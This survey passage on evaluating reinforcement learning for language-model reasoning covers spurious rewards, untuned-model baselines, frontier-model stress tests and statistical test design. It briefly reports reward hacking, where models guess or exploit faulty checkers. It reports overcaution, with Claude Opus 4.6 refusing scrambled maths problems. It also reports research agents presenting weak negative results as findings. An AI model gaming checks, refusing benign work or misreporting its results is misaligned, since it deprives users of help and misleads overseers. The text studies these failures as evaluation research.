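These gains look less mysterious given how easily prompting alone raised the untuned model's score. Making the model start its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score from 49.4% to 64.4%. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text added 19.4 points. The researchers found this prompt by trial and error, so it isn't typical. Still, it added almost as much as training with random rewards, without changing the model.

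Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a more general criticism in a 2025 essay. They compared the untuned models' scores reported in seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with scores from the models' developers or from standardised tests. In most of the papers, the reported scores for the untuned models were much too low. In several, the trained model scored lower than the untuned model does when properly tested. They suspected that the low scores came from unsuitable sampling settings, limits on answer length, missing examples in the prompt, and scoring programs that failed to read some answers.

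They acknowledge that some of their comparisons are uneven, because Alibaba tested its models with worked examples in the prompt, whereas many of the papers used none. But a method that is supposed to improve reasoning should at least raise scores more than adding a few examples to the prompt does.

Different groups report very different MATH-500 scores for the same untuned model, Qwen2.5-7B. Yue and colleagues measured 34.5%, Shao and colleagues 41.6%, and Zuo and colleagues 60.5%. If training brought the model to 75%, the gain would be 40.5 points over Yue and colleagues' score but 14.5 over Zuo and colleagues'.

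Transfer can look worse than it is when the baseline score understates the untuned model's ability. Suppose training improves a model's real ability by 5 points in both mathematics and law, but a confusing mathematics prompt had lowered the untuned model's score by 20 points, and training also removes that loss. The measured gains would be 25 points in mathematics and 5 in law, and a researcher might conclude that most of the improvement did not transfer.

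It can also make poor transfer look good. In the multiple-choice tests that Lyu rescored, fairer scoring cut the average gain outside mathematics from 22.5 points to 4.0. A 32B model trained with another method showed almost none of this effect, so researchers have to measure the correction for each model.

If faulty measurement explains a gain, most of it should disappear when researchers give the untuned model a better prompt and score its answers with a fairer program. They can check this without training anything.

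### How can a random reward change anything?

Training with GRPO on random rewards tends to make the tokens that a model already prefers more likely, even though random rewards should push each answer up as often as down. *Spurious Rewards* traces this to GRPO's limit on how far a probability may move in one round. In an example from Wu, Zhang and colleagues, a token has a probability of 0.85 and the limit is 20% either way. The upper limit is then 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it never stops an increase, whereas the lower limit of 0.68 can stop a decrease.

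One of these preferences, in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is to write Python code in its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers to MATH-500 contained code. Of those answers, 60.9% were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with random rewards, more than 90% of its answers contained code. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, the use of code no longer rose reliably, and scores went up or down by chance.

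This explanation is not settled. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that, under random rewards, the limit mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. According to the paper, its training problems were probably not in Qwen's earlier training text, but the model could still have memorised test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, concludes that the limit, contamination and the model's general strength all remain possible explanations, because the studies use different prompts, settings and models.

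### Where do the surprising results appear?

Wu and colleagues, in *Mirage or Method?*, tested whether surprising results depend on how well a model already fits the task, which they measured by pass@k. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems for the mathematics tests and on simple logic puzzles from SynLogic for the others. These are some of its scores, in per cent:

| Test | Untuned | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Correct rewards, one training problem |
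|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 58.7–65.2 |
| KOR-Bench, operations | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.4–69.2 |
| BBH | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 | 39.9–43.1 |
| SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.8–2.4 |

KOR-Bench is designed to test reasoning that depends little on prior knowledge. On its questions about operations, the untuned model already had a high pass@k, and training with random rewards or on a single problem produced large gains. On SynLogic and BBH, where *Mirage or Method?* classes the model's fit to the tasks as weak, training on a single problem gave no real improvement, and random rewards helped slightly on one benchmark and hurt performance on the other. Training with correct rewards on the full training set improved performance on all of these tasks.

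The results for operations are also evidence that contamination does not explain everything. Given the first part of each question, neither Qwen nor Llama could complete any of them, yet random rewards raised Llama's score on these questions too, from 60.4% to 69.2%. But rewarding only the format of the answer raised Llama's score by 8.4 points, about as much as random rewards did, and Qwen's by 10, so part of the gain probably came from better presentation.

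Researchers can use this to tell whether a model is learning something new or mostly using abilities it already has. If random rewards or a single problem produce most of the gain, the model probably had the ability already. If the gain requires correct rewards and plenty of data, as on SynLogic, the model is learning more from the training. Gains can also be narrow. The model trained on one puzzle quickly improved on others of the same type, provided it had sometimes solved the training puzzle beforehand, but it did not improve on other types.

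*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) similarly uses random rewards to find out what a model can already do. One experiment trained OLMo-2 on prompts containing strings of random tokens, either alone or with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The two versions led to sharply different scores. Since the rewards were random in both, the difference must have come from the behaviour that the instruction brought out. Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern, so random rewards can affect more than one family of models.

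### Right answers reached the wrong way

A checker that looks only at the final answer can reward bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues print a solution by the untuned Qwen2.5-7B to an AIME problem about 900 residents and the things they own. In one step, the model added 195, 367, 562 and 900 and got 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracted 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancelled, so the model still got 1,119 and reached the right answer, 73. Yue and colleagues had chosen this solution by hand as an example of correct reasoning, so such errors are evidently easy to miss.

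An occasional lucky guess does little damage if sound reasoning is rewarded more often. The danger is greater when the model's attempts at sound reasoning usually fail. If careful calculation gives the right answer 5% of the time and a quick guess gives it 20% of the time, training will favour the guess. This probably happened to the 3B model in Lu and colleagues' causal experiments, which started out too weak at calculation and learned to state probabilities without calculating them.

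Such a model would improve on the problems where guessing works and fail on the rest, but there is little direct evidence that this is common in mathematics training. Yue and colleagues took GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time and looked for at least one right answer with sound reasoning. They found one for 24 of the 25 problems that the untuned model had solved, and for 23 of the 25 that the trained model had solved. These results don't suggest that training did much harm, but the test is lenient, because a problem passes if one solution is sound, even if the others are bad.

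Bangera and Gupta planted mistakes in worked solutions and tried to detect them from OLMo-2-1B's internal activity. Their detection scores were between 0.80 and 0.84 at every stage of training, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. By this measure, training did not change how well the model's internal activity reflected mistakes.

A model also has to find a shortcut before training can reward it. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model can't learn to exploit a faulty checker if it is too weak to produce answers that fool the checker. The paper also notes that Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting the checker even after researchers had prepared it to do so, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

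Researchers could separate this explanation from the others by grading the reasoning as well as the answers, before and after training. If shortcuts are responsible, the share of right answers that rest on sound reasoning should fall as the score rises. The losses should also occur mostly on problems where the shortcut and the proper method give different answers.

### Choosing among existing behaviours

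A model may have several ways of responding to the same question, and training may change which one it uses. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built small language models to show how this could cause failures to generalise. Each model had more than one pattern of behaviour, and each pattern did well in some settings and badly in others. Reinforcement learning in one setting then favoured whichever pattern earned the most reward there.

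In the simplest experiment, accuracy rose from 40% to 63% in the training setting but fell from 40% to zero in the other setting. Both settings used the same questions, so the fall can't have been due to harder questions. The model also had not lost the ability to answer them, since it answered them well in the training setting. Training the model in the other setting instead produced the opposite result.

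The researchers designed these models to fail, and they don't expect natural failures to look much like this. The experiment shows that a model's training score can rise while the model fails completely elsewhere, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary models.

Barzdukas and colleagues also analysed an idealised case in which training can change only how often a model uses each behaviour. Every behaviour that earns less than the highest average reward eventually disappears. If two behaviours earn the same reward, the one that was more common at first pulls further ahead. The reward doesn't distinguish between them, even if only one works in other settings.

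The Qwen models' use of code is a milder, natural example of training changing which behaviour a model shows. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate when it wrote code, and most kinds of reward made it write code more often. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its answers but got only 39.9% of those right, compared with 61.5% of the others. Training made this model use code less, and the problems where it switched away from code accounted for 93.9% of its average gain. In both models, much of the improvement came from choosing the better of two methods the model already used.

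A model's choice of method can depend on how a problem is presented. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped using code when they retold a problem as a different story. If training strengthens a method only for problems that look like textbook exercises, the gain may not carry over to the same mathematics in other words. Testing the trained model on retold problems would show whether this happens. If it does, telling the model which method to use should recover most of the lost score, whereas a model that lacked the skill would still fail.

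## Do larger and stronger models show the same failures?

Most controlled experiments on reinforcement learning use open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The clearest exception is the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code. The strongest models of late 2026 pass many stress tests that small models fail, but they still do badly on some. Outsiders mostly can't tell how much reinforcement learning contributed to either result, because developers rarely publish a model's scores from before that training.

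Some failures of small models should fade as models improve. In Lu and colleagues' causal experiments, the 3B model gave up calculating, while the larger models improved greatly. But a stronger model could also give up calculating on problems so hard that its careful attempts usually fail, and tests built for small models wouldn't detect this.

### New numbers and scrambled text

There is little evidence on how the strongest models handle problems whose numbers have been changed. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, on 1,000 grade-school problems with new names and numbers. Its accuracy fell by only 1.3 percentage points when it reasoned in words. The large models in *VAR-MATH* lost more accuracy, but on harder problems. No similar test of GPT-6 Astra or its late-2026 rivals seems to have been published.

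*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* scrambled the text of AIME problems in 13 ways without changing the numbers. For example, it reversed the order of the words, or wrote the problem back and forth across a grid. The prompt explained how to decode the text where necessary. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, compared with 47% for the open model Qwen3-30B and 53% for a 7B model from Nvidia. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52%, mainly because it refused to answer rather than because it made mathematical errors. Its safety filters may have misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. The refusals are still a failure for anyone using the model.

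The paper partly attributes the open models' drops in accuracy to "RL paradigms", but it tested no checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. One of the models that fell to zero on some kinds of scrambling was a 70B model that DeepSeek had trained to reason with SFT alone. The test also marked answers wrong if they reached 32,000 tokens, so some models may have run out of tokens while decoding the scrambled text.

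Size alone doesn't seem to prevent these failures. In a related experiment, models had to solve several unrelated problems in one prompt, and only the last answer was scored. Accuracy fell for open models of every size from 7B to 120B parameters, while the commercial models lost less accuracy.

The reported drop for GPT-6 Astra, a current model, is much larger. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. It may have relied on known flaws described in its training data, or the new targets may be harder. Testing an earlier version of the model on both benchmarks would help show whether reinforcement learning made any difference.

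### Physics with different laws

Current models also have not been tested directly on mathematics problems whose premises contradict the usual rules, like the one that put subtraction before multiplication. In the closest test, by Wu and Xiao, GPT-6 Astra almost always followed the new definition of a word or symbol, but that is much easier than working through a whole problem under a strange rule.

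Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, set a different challenge. The models read 12 everyday descriptions of a world where force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration, so that a pushed block moves at full speed at once and stops when the push ends. Nobody told them the law. They had to work out the rules, restate them in a usable form and predict what would happen in new situations. Judges also checked whether the rules formed an economical, connected set. Each model had five trials, and these are the numbers it passed:

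| Model | Finding the rules | Restating them | Predictions | Organisation | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The overall pass rate of 6 out of 15 understates how well the models reasoned about strange physics. GPT-5.5 gave the right rules and predictions every time, and failed three trials only because its rules were repetitive or poorly connected. Across all three models, the predictions passed in 14 of the 15 trials. Gemini made a more serious mistake in four trials, where it brought back the ordinary law of motion.

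In a harder test, set in a world where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second, no trial passed. The models nearly always predicted the right direction of change but often calculated the wrong amount, because they went back to the equations of real physics. Smaller models failed in a similar way on contrary premises. However, the rule is hard to apply consistently. If a wheel's radius and the speed of its rim both shrink by 1% per second, its rate of rotation should stay the same, but under the rule that rate must fall too. Some of the "wrong" amounts may come from reasonable attempts to resolve this contradiction.

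*The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six models open-ended questions about imagined changes to the world. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.11. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. The scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but without matching questions about the real world, they don't show how much the imagined changes lowered performance.

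### Harder puzzles and unfamiliar games

Some failures have disappeared quickly. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested 51 models on logic puzzles and found success rates at or near zero for those released before late 2024. These included o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. OpenAI's o3 reached 3.0% in early 2025, and scores rose sharply from about November 2025. Reinforcement learning was evidently not enough for o1, but the later rise could have come from more of it, better pretraining, or both.

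In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), three leading models of April 2026 solved none of the 200 puzzles in each of three sets: hard Sudoku, mazes and a snowflake-shaped variant of Sudoku. By October, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 solved hard snowflake puzzles almost every time, usually in under a minute. The two tests used snowflake puzzles from different versions of the generator, so the comparison isn't exact.

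The same models still had trouble with the hard Sudoku set, but many of their failures were attempts that never finished. Out of 50 puzzles, Opus 5.5 hit its output limit on 14, and the service running GPT-6.1 Sol returned an error on 11. The success rate by itself therefore doesn't show that these models can't handle long chains of deduction.

Current models also do extremely well on some new problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In *Darmok* (2026), it solved championship cryptic crosswords without an error in all 21 attempts. It also completed the 2026 final on the day of the event, when the puzzle was new, so it can't have memorised the solution. It took 5 minutes 38 seconds, compared with 10 minutes 5 seconds for the human winner.

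These results make it implausible that the strongest models only repeat familiar solutions. They don't rule out narrower weaknesses, which other tests have found:

- *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) asked models to count shapes, regions and tangled loops in pictures, among other visual tasks. GPT-5.5 got 9 of 85 questions right and Claude Fable 5 got 3, while people averaged 96.1%.
- *Witness* (2026) put 18 models into 17 unpublished puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Every model solved only a minority of the levels, and 12 never completed a game.
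- *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) used puzzles written by people. Current models solved most plain riddles but often failed when a puzzle hid information in its layout or presentation.

GPT-6.1 Sol failed 44 of the puzzles in *Puzzling-Bench* that every model answered without a technical error, and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 32 of those 44. Two companies' training methods are unlikely to share every flaw, so this overlap suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the puzzles themselves or from something common to all language models.

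GPT-6 Astra did far better than the models in *Witness* on another set of unfamiliar games, ARC-AGI-3, but its score depended heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its earlier reasoning. A study that compared two models through different harnesses could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of training.

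### When the test is wrong

Faulty problems can account for a larger share of a model's apparent errors as the model gets better. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 3 problems in every 100. If a model scores 60%, at most 3 of its 40 apparent errors are due to the key. If a model scores 95%, the key could account for up to 3 of the 5 answers marked wrong.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts checked six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them, including wrong solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. Of the apparent model failures they examined, 63% were due to errors in the benchmarks. The models were much better at physics than their published scores suggested.

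Faults in the test software can also make a model appear to fail. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) originally reported that GPT-5.4, when set to reason briefly, applied a chain of legal-style exceptions correctly in only 7 of 11 cases. In a careful repeat, the model got all 11 right. The paper withdrew the finding and attributed the earlier result to a probable fault in the test harness.

### Are models better at tasks that a program can check?

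RLVR needs tasks with checkable answers, so we might expect it to improve performance on those tasks more than on others. Yin and colleagues found that conversation improved less with a verifier than with a reward model, which fits this expectation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between current models' abilities on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

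Their main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), in which agents had six days and $3,000 to spend on model use to answer the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

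The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying a better approach, and they spent less than half of the $3,000. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

This is good evidence that those agents couldn't do research at that level, although it covers only two papers and the graders knew that an AI had written them. It is weaker evidence that the agents failed because the work was open-ended, since its length could also explain the failure. The original projects took people months, whereas most checkable benchmark tasks are much shorter. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need open-ended and checkable tasks of similar length. Supporting the word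 "growing" would also require measurements at more than one time, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to collect.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a smaller part of research, choosing the better of two AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while other experienced researchers would agree on an estimated 77%. The model's score has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is only slightly better than guessing but clearly worse than the researchers' score. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the model used very little reasoning and no web search. More effort might raise both scores.

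OpenAI's figures for its own agents don't fit a simple split between checkable and open-ended work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded without help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If anything, serving code should be easier to check than monitoring, because a program can run it and measure its speed and output.

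In the same data, the agents completed longer tasks less often. In October, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. However, OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise may not be due to better models alone.

The visual exam is another awkward case for the split. A program can check every answer, yet the models failed nearly all of it.

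### What a laboratory would have to publish

These uneven results don't show whether reinforcement learning widened or narrowed the gaps between tasks, because they don't include scores from before the training. OpenAI reported 79% on monitoring and 25% on serving code. Suppose the model would have scored 74% and 5% before reinforcement learning. The training would then have added 5 points to monitoring and 20 to serving code, narrowing the gap. If the earlier scores were instead 35% and 20%, the training would have added 44 points to monitoring and 5 to serving code, creating most of the gap.

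OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model's abilities to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together. This is probably accurate, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. A laboratory could answer much of that question by testing the version of the model saved just before reinforcement learning on the same tasks, with the same harness, output limit and number of attempts. It would also need to report the number of tasks, so that readers could judge how much of any difference might be due to chance, and explain which kinds of task the training rewarded and how.

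The earlier version might fail only because it hadn't learned to operate the harness. Giving a copy of that version a little supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the format would provide a fairer baseline. If the laboratory alternated between SFT and reinforcement learning, it would need scores from before and after each stage.

Even then, a large gain on checkable tasks and a small one on open-ended tasks might only mean that performance on open-ended tasks is harder to improve by any method. The best evidence would come from training two copies of the same model with the same amount of computation, one only on checkable tasks and the other on a mixture of both. That would be very expensive with a frontier model, but a laboratory could do it with a smaller one from the same family. Publishing the before-and-after scores would cost far less and would reveal little about how the laboratory trains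 its models.

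## How should a stress test be designed and read?

To claim that reinforcement learning made a model fragile, a researcher needs to test both the trained and untuned models on both the original and altered problems. Reliably detecting a 5-point change also takes hundreds or even thousands of problems, far more than the 40 or 80 per bin in Chen and colleagues' tests.

### A procedure

A researcher might suspect that reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics makes a model worse at following unusual rules, such as a new order of operations.

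1. Write down the claim before running the test. "The trained model does badly", "training made it worse" and "the gain is smaller here" require different comparisons, and a researcher who decides afterwards can pick the most striking one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, also advises evaluators to define what they are measuring in advance.

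2. Change one feature. Each altered problem should be a twin of an original, with the same topic, length and numbers as far as possible. If the twin also has longer calculations, a lower score could come from either change. A second set of twins, with new rules that contradict nothing the model knows, can serve as a control.

3. Check the altered problems. Two people should solve each one independently, without seeing the answer key, and confirm that its answer differs from the original's. Asking whether a problem is solvable isn't enough, because a solvable problem can have a wrong key. An easy question about the new rule, like the base-9 counting question, shows whether the model understood it.

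4. Measure difficulty. One method is to see how often models other than the one being tested solve each version. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) compared the models in its own study in this way, using separate question sets in English and Indian languages. The models got 62% of the English questions right and 48% of the others, so the paper does not blame language alone for differences between the two sets. For unusual rules, however, the other models may share the habit under study, so it's worth testing some people too.

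5. Test the untuned model fairly. Both models need the same scoring program, output limit, hardware and software. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found that one model's score on the 2024 AIME varied by up to 8% between computer clusters. Prompts and sampling settings can differ if each model gets the ones that suit it best. If the untuned model scores far below its developer's published figure, the researcher should find out why before going on.

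6. Add a model trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), if the claim is about reinforcement learning in particular. It should start from the same untuned model and use the same questions, with worked solutions. If it loses as much on the altered problems, the cause may be further training of any kind.

7. Choose settings and saved versions of the model on separate problems. Suppose ten saved versions are equally good, but chance moves each score by about 2 points. The best of the ten will then score about 3 points too high on average. The International Network suggests using 70–80% of the problems for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but calls this a rule of thumb. With 300 altered problems, it would leave only 60 to 90 for the final test, so it would be better to do most of the tuning on other problems.

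8. Repeat the training. If gains vary by 3 points from one training run to the next, a single run leaves an error of about 3 points however many problems the test has. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), a study of difficulty labels in RLVR, trained five models for each of its five conditions.

9. Report all four scores, by difficulty level as well as on average, with the number of problems and the margins of error. If a model improves only on problems of medium difficulty and the test has few of them, the average will hardly move, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out.

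### The comparison that isolates the training

The four scores give two gains from training, one on each set of problems. The difference between these gains is called a difference of differences:

(trained − untuned on the altered set) − (trained − untuned on the original set)

A negative result means that the gain was smaller on the altered problems. Here is an invented example, in per cent:

| | Original problems | Altered problems | Fall |
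|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Trained model | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Gain from training | +10 | +20 | |

Here, training raised the score by 10 points on the original set and 20 on the altered set, so the difference of differences is 20 − 10, or +10 points. In the earlier example, the gains were 15 and 5 points, so the difference of differences was 5 − 15, or −10. The trained model scores 30 points lower on the altered set than on the original in both examples, so that fall alone doesn't show whether training made the model more or less robust.

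Subtracting the untuned scores removes any difficulty that lowers both models' scores equally, but not every fault in the test. Suppose an untuned model can solve 80% of the original problems and 60% of the altered ones, but puts only half of its answers in the required box. It will score 40% and 30%. If training only makes the model box every answer, the scores rise to 80% and 60%. The gain is 40 points on the original problems and 30 on the altered ones, so the difference of differences is −10 points. The training would seem to transfer poorly, even though it changed only the format. Scoring answers wherever they appear avoids this problem.

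The scale also matters when one score is near its ceiling. If training raises the original score from 90% to 95% and the altered score from 50% to 60%, the altered set gains more in points but less in odds. The odds of a right answer rise from 9 to 19 on the original set, a factor of 2.1, and from 1 to 1.5 on the altered set, a factor of 1.5. Hu and colleagues' pooled test compares odds, so it could support a different conclusion from a comparison of points. When the two scales disagree, it is safest to choose an original set on which the untuned model scores well below the ceiling.

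A simple check is to run the whole analysis on two sets of answers from the untuned model, treating one set as if it came from a trained model. The true difference is zero, so a large measured difference would reveal a fault in the method. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test.

### How many problems does it take to detect 5 points?

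Miller gives a formula for planning a test. With the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v ÷ d²

where n is the number of problems, d is the change to detect and v is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a single problem. For a 5-point change, d is 0.05.

In the first case, a trained and an untuned model answer separate sets of problems, and both score near 50%. Each problem is scored 0 or 1, so the variance for each model is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The two variances add, so v is 0.5 and n is 7.84 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,570. Each model needs its own set of 1,570 problems, for a total of 3,140.

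Now suppose both models answer the same problems and their scores have a correlation of 0.5. Then v is 0.25 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25, and n is about 785. The researcher needs a quarter as many problems and half as many answers.

Pairing helps because models tend to fail on the same problems. If each model is tested on a different set, one may score higher because its problems happened to be easier. When both get the same set, an unusually hard problem tends to lower both scores, so it has less effect on the difference between them. The evidence comes from the problems that only one model solves. Suppose that, out of 785 problems, the trained model solves 118 that the untuned model missed and misses 79 that the untuned model solved. The net gain is 39 problems, or 5 percentage points. Dividing 39 by the square root of 197, the number of problems that only one model solved, gives 2.8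 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This is McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists for paired pass-or-fail results. It requires the results for each problem, so researchers should publish those as well as the averages.

The correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable planning figure. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the paired variance is close to p(1 − p), where p is a model's score. At a score of 50%, that is 0.25, which matches the variance used above. A trained model and its untuned version may be more alike than most pairs, in which case the test needs fewer problems.

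Sampling several answers to each problem can save even more. On MATH-500, Wang found that the error from the choice of problems was typically less than half the error from sampling answers. The choice of problems would then account for at most a fifth of the variance. Averaging ten answers from each model divides the other four fifths by ten, which leaves at most 28% of the original variance:

| Comparison (scores near 50%, 5-point change) | Problems needed |
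|---|---|
| Separate problems for each model | 1,570 per model |
| Same problems, one answer from each model | 785 |
| Same problems, average of ten answers from each model | about 220 |
| Difference of differences, unrelated original and altered sets, one answer | 1,570 per set |

The number in the last row is larger than the number in the second because the difference between two gains includes the errors of both. Using twins can reduce this number. If the gains on an original problem and its twin have a correlation of 0.3, the researcher needs 30% fewer problems, or about 1,100 pairs.

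These figures are for one pair of models and don't cover variation between training runs. The formula is also less reliable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars tend to be much too narrow on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred problems. It recommends other methods, including Bayesian ones, and provides software for them.

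*A Sober Look* has results that show how hard a small test is to interpret. Three groups had used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 20.7% on the 2024 AIME and 8.7% on the 2025 AIME. These are the gains, in percentage points, from scores averaged over ten runs:

| Trained model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 | Difference of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo | +2.0 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
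| Oat-Zero | +7.3 | +0.1 | −7.2 |
| LIMR | +10.0 | −0.9 | −10.9 |

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* interprets this pattern, too, as overfitting. With 30 problems per test and one answer per problem, Wang's rule gives LIMR's difference of differences a standard error of about 9 points. If averaging ten answers reduces the standard error as much as it does on MATH-500, it falls to about 5 points. LIMR's result would then be about two standard errors from zero, and Oat-Zero's less than one and a half. The 2025 problems were also harder for the untuned model, which had probably seen some of the 2024 ones. The results suggest that these gains are partly specific to the older test, but they can't show whether overfitting during reinforcement learning is the reason.

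### Where should the problems come from?

Researchers can use an existing test, generate variants from templates or write new problems. Each option has different weaknesses:

| Kind of test | Cost | Leakage into training text | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed public set | Low, since the problems already exist | High, and it grows with age | Often good, since many problems come from real exams |
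| Template-generated | High for each template, then almost nothing for each variant | Low for answers, but the method may be familiar | Mixed, since some values give odd or harder problems |
| Freshly written | High for every problem | Low until publication | Good if the writers know the intended use |

Template variants are easy to generate, but variants of one template are not independent, so a test with many variants of few templates can be less precise than its size suggests. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small Qwen model on *GSM-Symbolic* problems. The standard deviation of the model's score was 2.7 points on 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points on 100 problems made up of ten variants from each of ten templates. A 10-point difference between two models on the ten-template test could easily be due to chance.

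The standard formula for this effect multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ measures how similar the results on those variants are. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74. With ten variants, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or about 7.7 times as large, so 100 problems give about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. The measured increase was larger, because 100 templates were a large share of the collection, which made scores on them unusually steady. Going from five to ten variants per template reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%, so writing more templates is usually better than adding variants.

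Other kinds of grouping matter less. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding agents on real software projects, the standard deviation was 7.1 points for 40 random tasks and 9.0 points for 40 tasks from only two projects. ρ also depends on the model. For a stress test, the relevant ρ measures how similar the gains are across variants, and gains may be less similar than single scores.

Variants still help measure performance on each problem more precisely. In *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025), averaging over 20 altered versions of the problems narrowed the error bars and changed the ranking of some small models. The analysis should treat each template as one unit, for example by averaging its variants' scores before calculating the standard error.

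New problems are the best protection against leakage, but their difficulty is harder to control, as the two AIME tests show. Writing an altered version of each problem in an existing set keeps the comparison close, but the originals may have leaked. If the untuned model remembers some of their answers, it will score too high on the originals, and the gain from training may look too small there. A third set of new, unaltered problems would reveal this.

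Keeping the new problems private slows leakage, but it also prevents outsiders from finding errors in the answer key. One compromise is to publish a random sample at first and the rest when the study ends.

### Chen and colleagues' three principles

Chen and colleagues propose three principles for better benchmarks:

- Difficulty: report results at each level, so that success on easy problems can't hide failure on hard ones.
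- Distribution: include problems at a range of distances from the training problems.
- Contrary premises: include problems where the stated rule conflicts with what the model has learned.

(The paper's abstract gives a different list, "sufficient difficulty, balanced evaluation, and distributional robustness", which leaves out contrary premises.)

These are sensible ways to widen a benchmark, but they cover only which problems to include and how to divide the results. They don't require a score for the untuned model, a check of the answer key or a minimum number of problems. A benchmark could follow all three and still give no information about whether reinforcement learning caused a failure, and their own contrary-premise test gives none.

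Dividing the results also increases the number of problems needed. Detecting a 5-point gain at each of five levels would take up to 785 problems per level, or nearly 4,000 in total, with one answer per problem. False alarms also become more likely. If training has no effect and the five levels are independent, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant change at the 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

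Statistical corrections can allow for this. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing evaluation results, applied one to a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. But corrections make real changes harder to detect, so a researcher with a limited budget may do better to choose one level in advance as the main test. The results at the other levels can then suggest what to test next.
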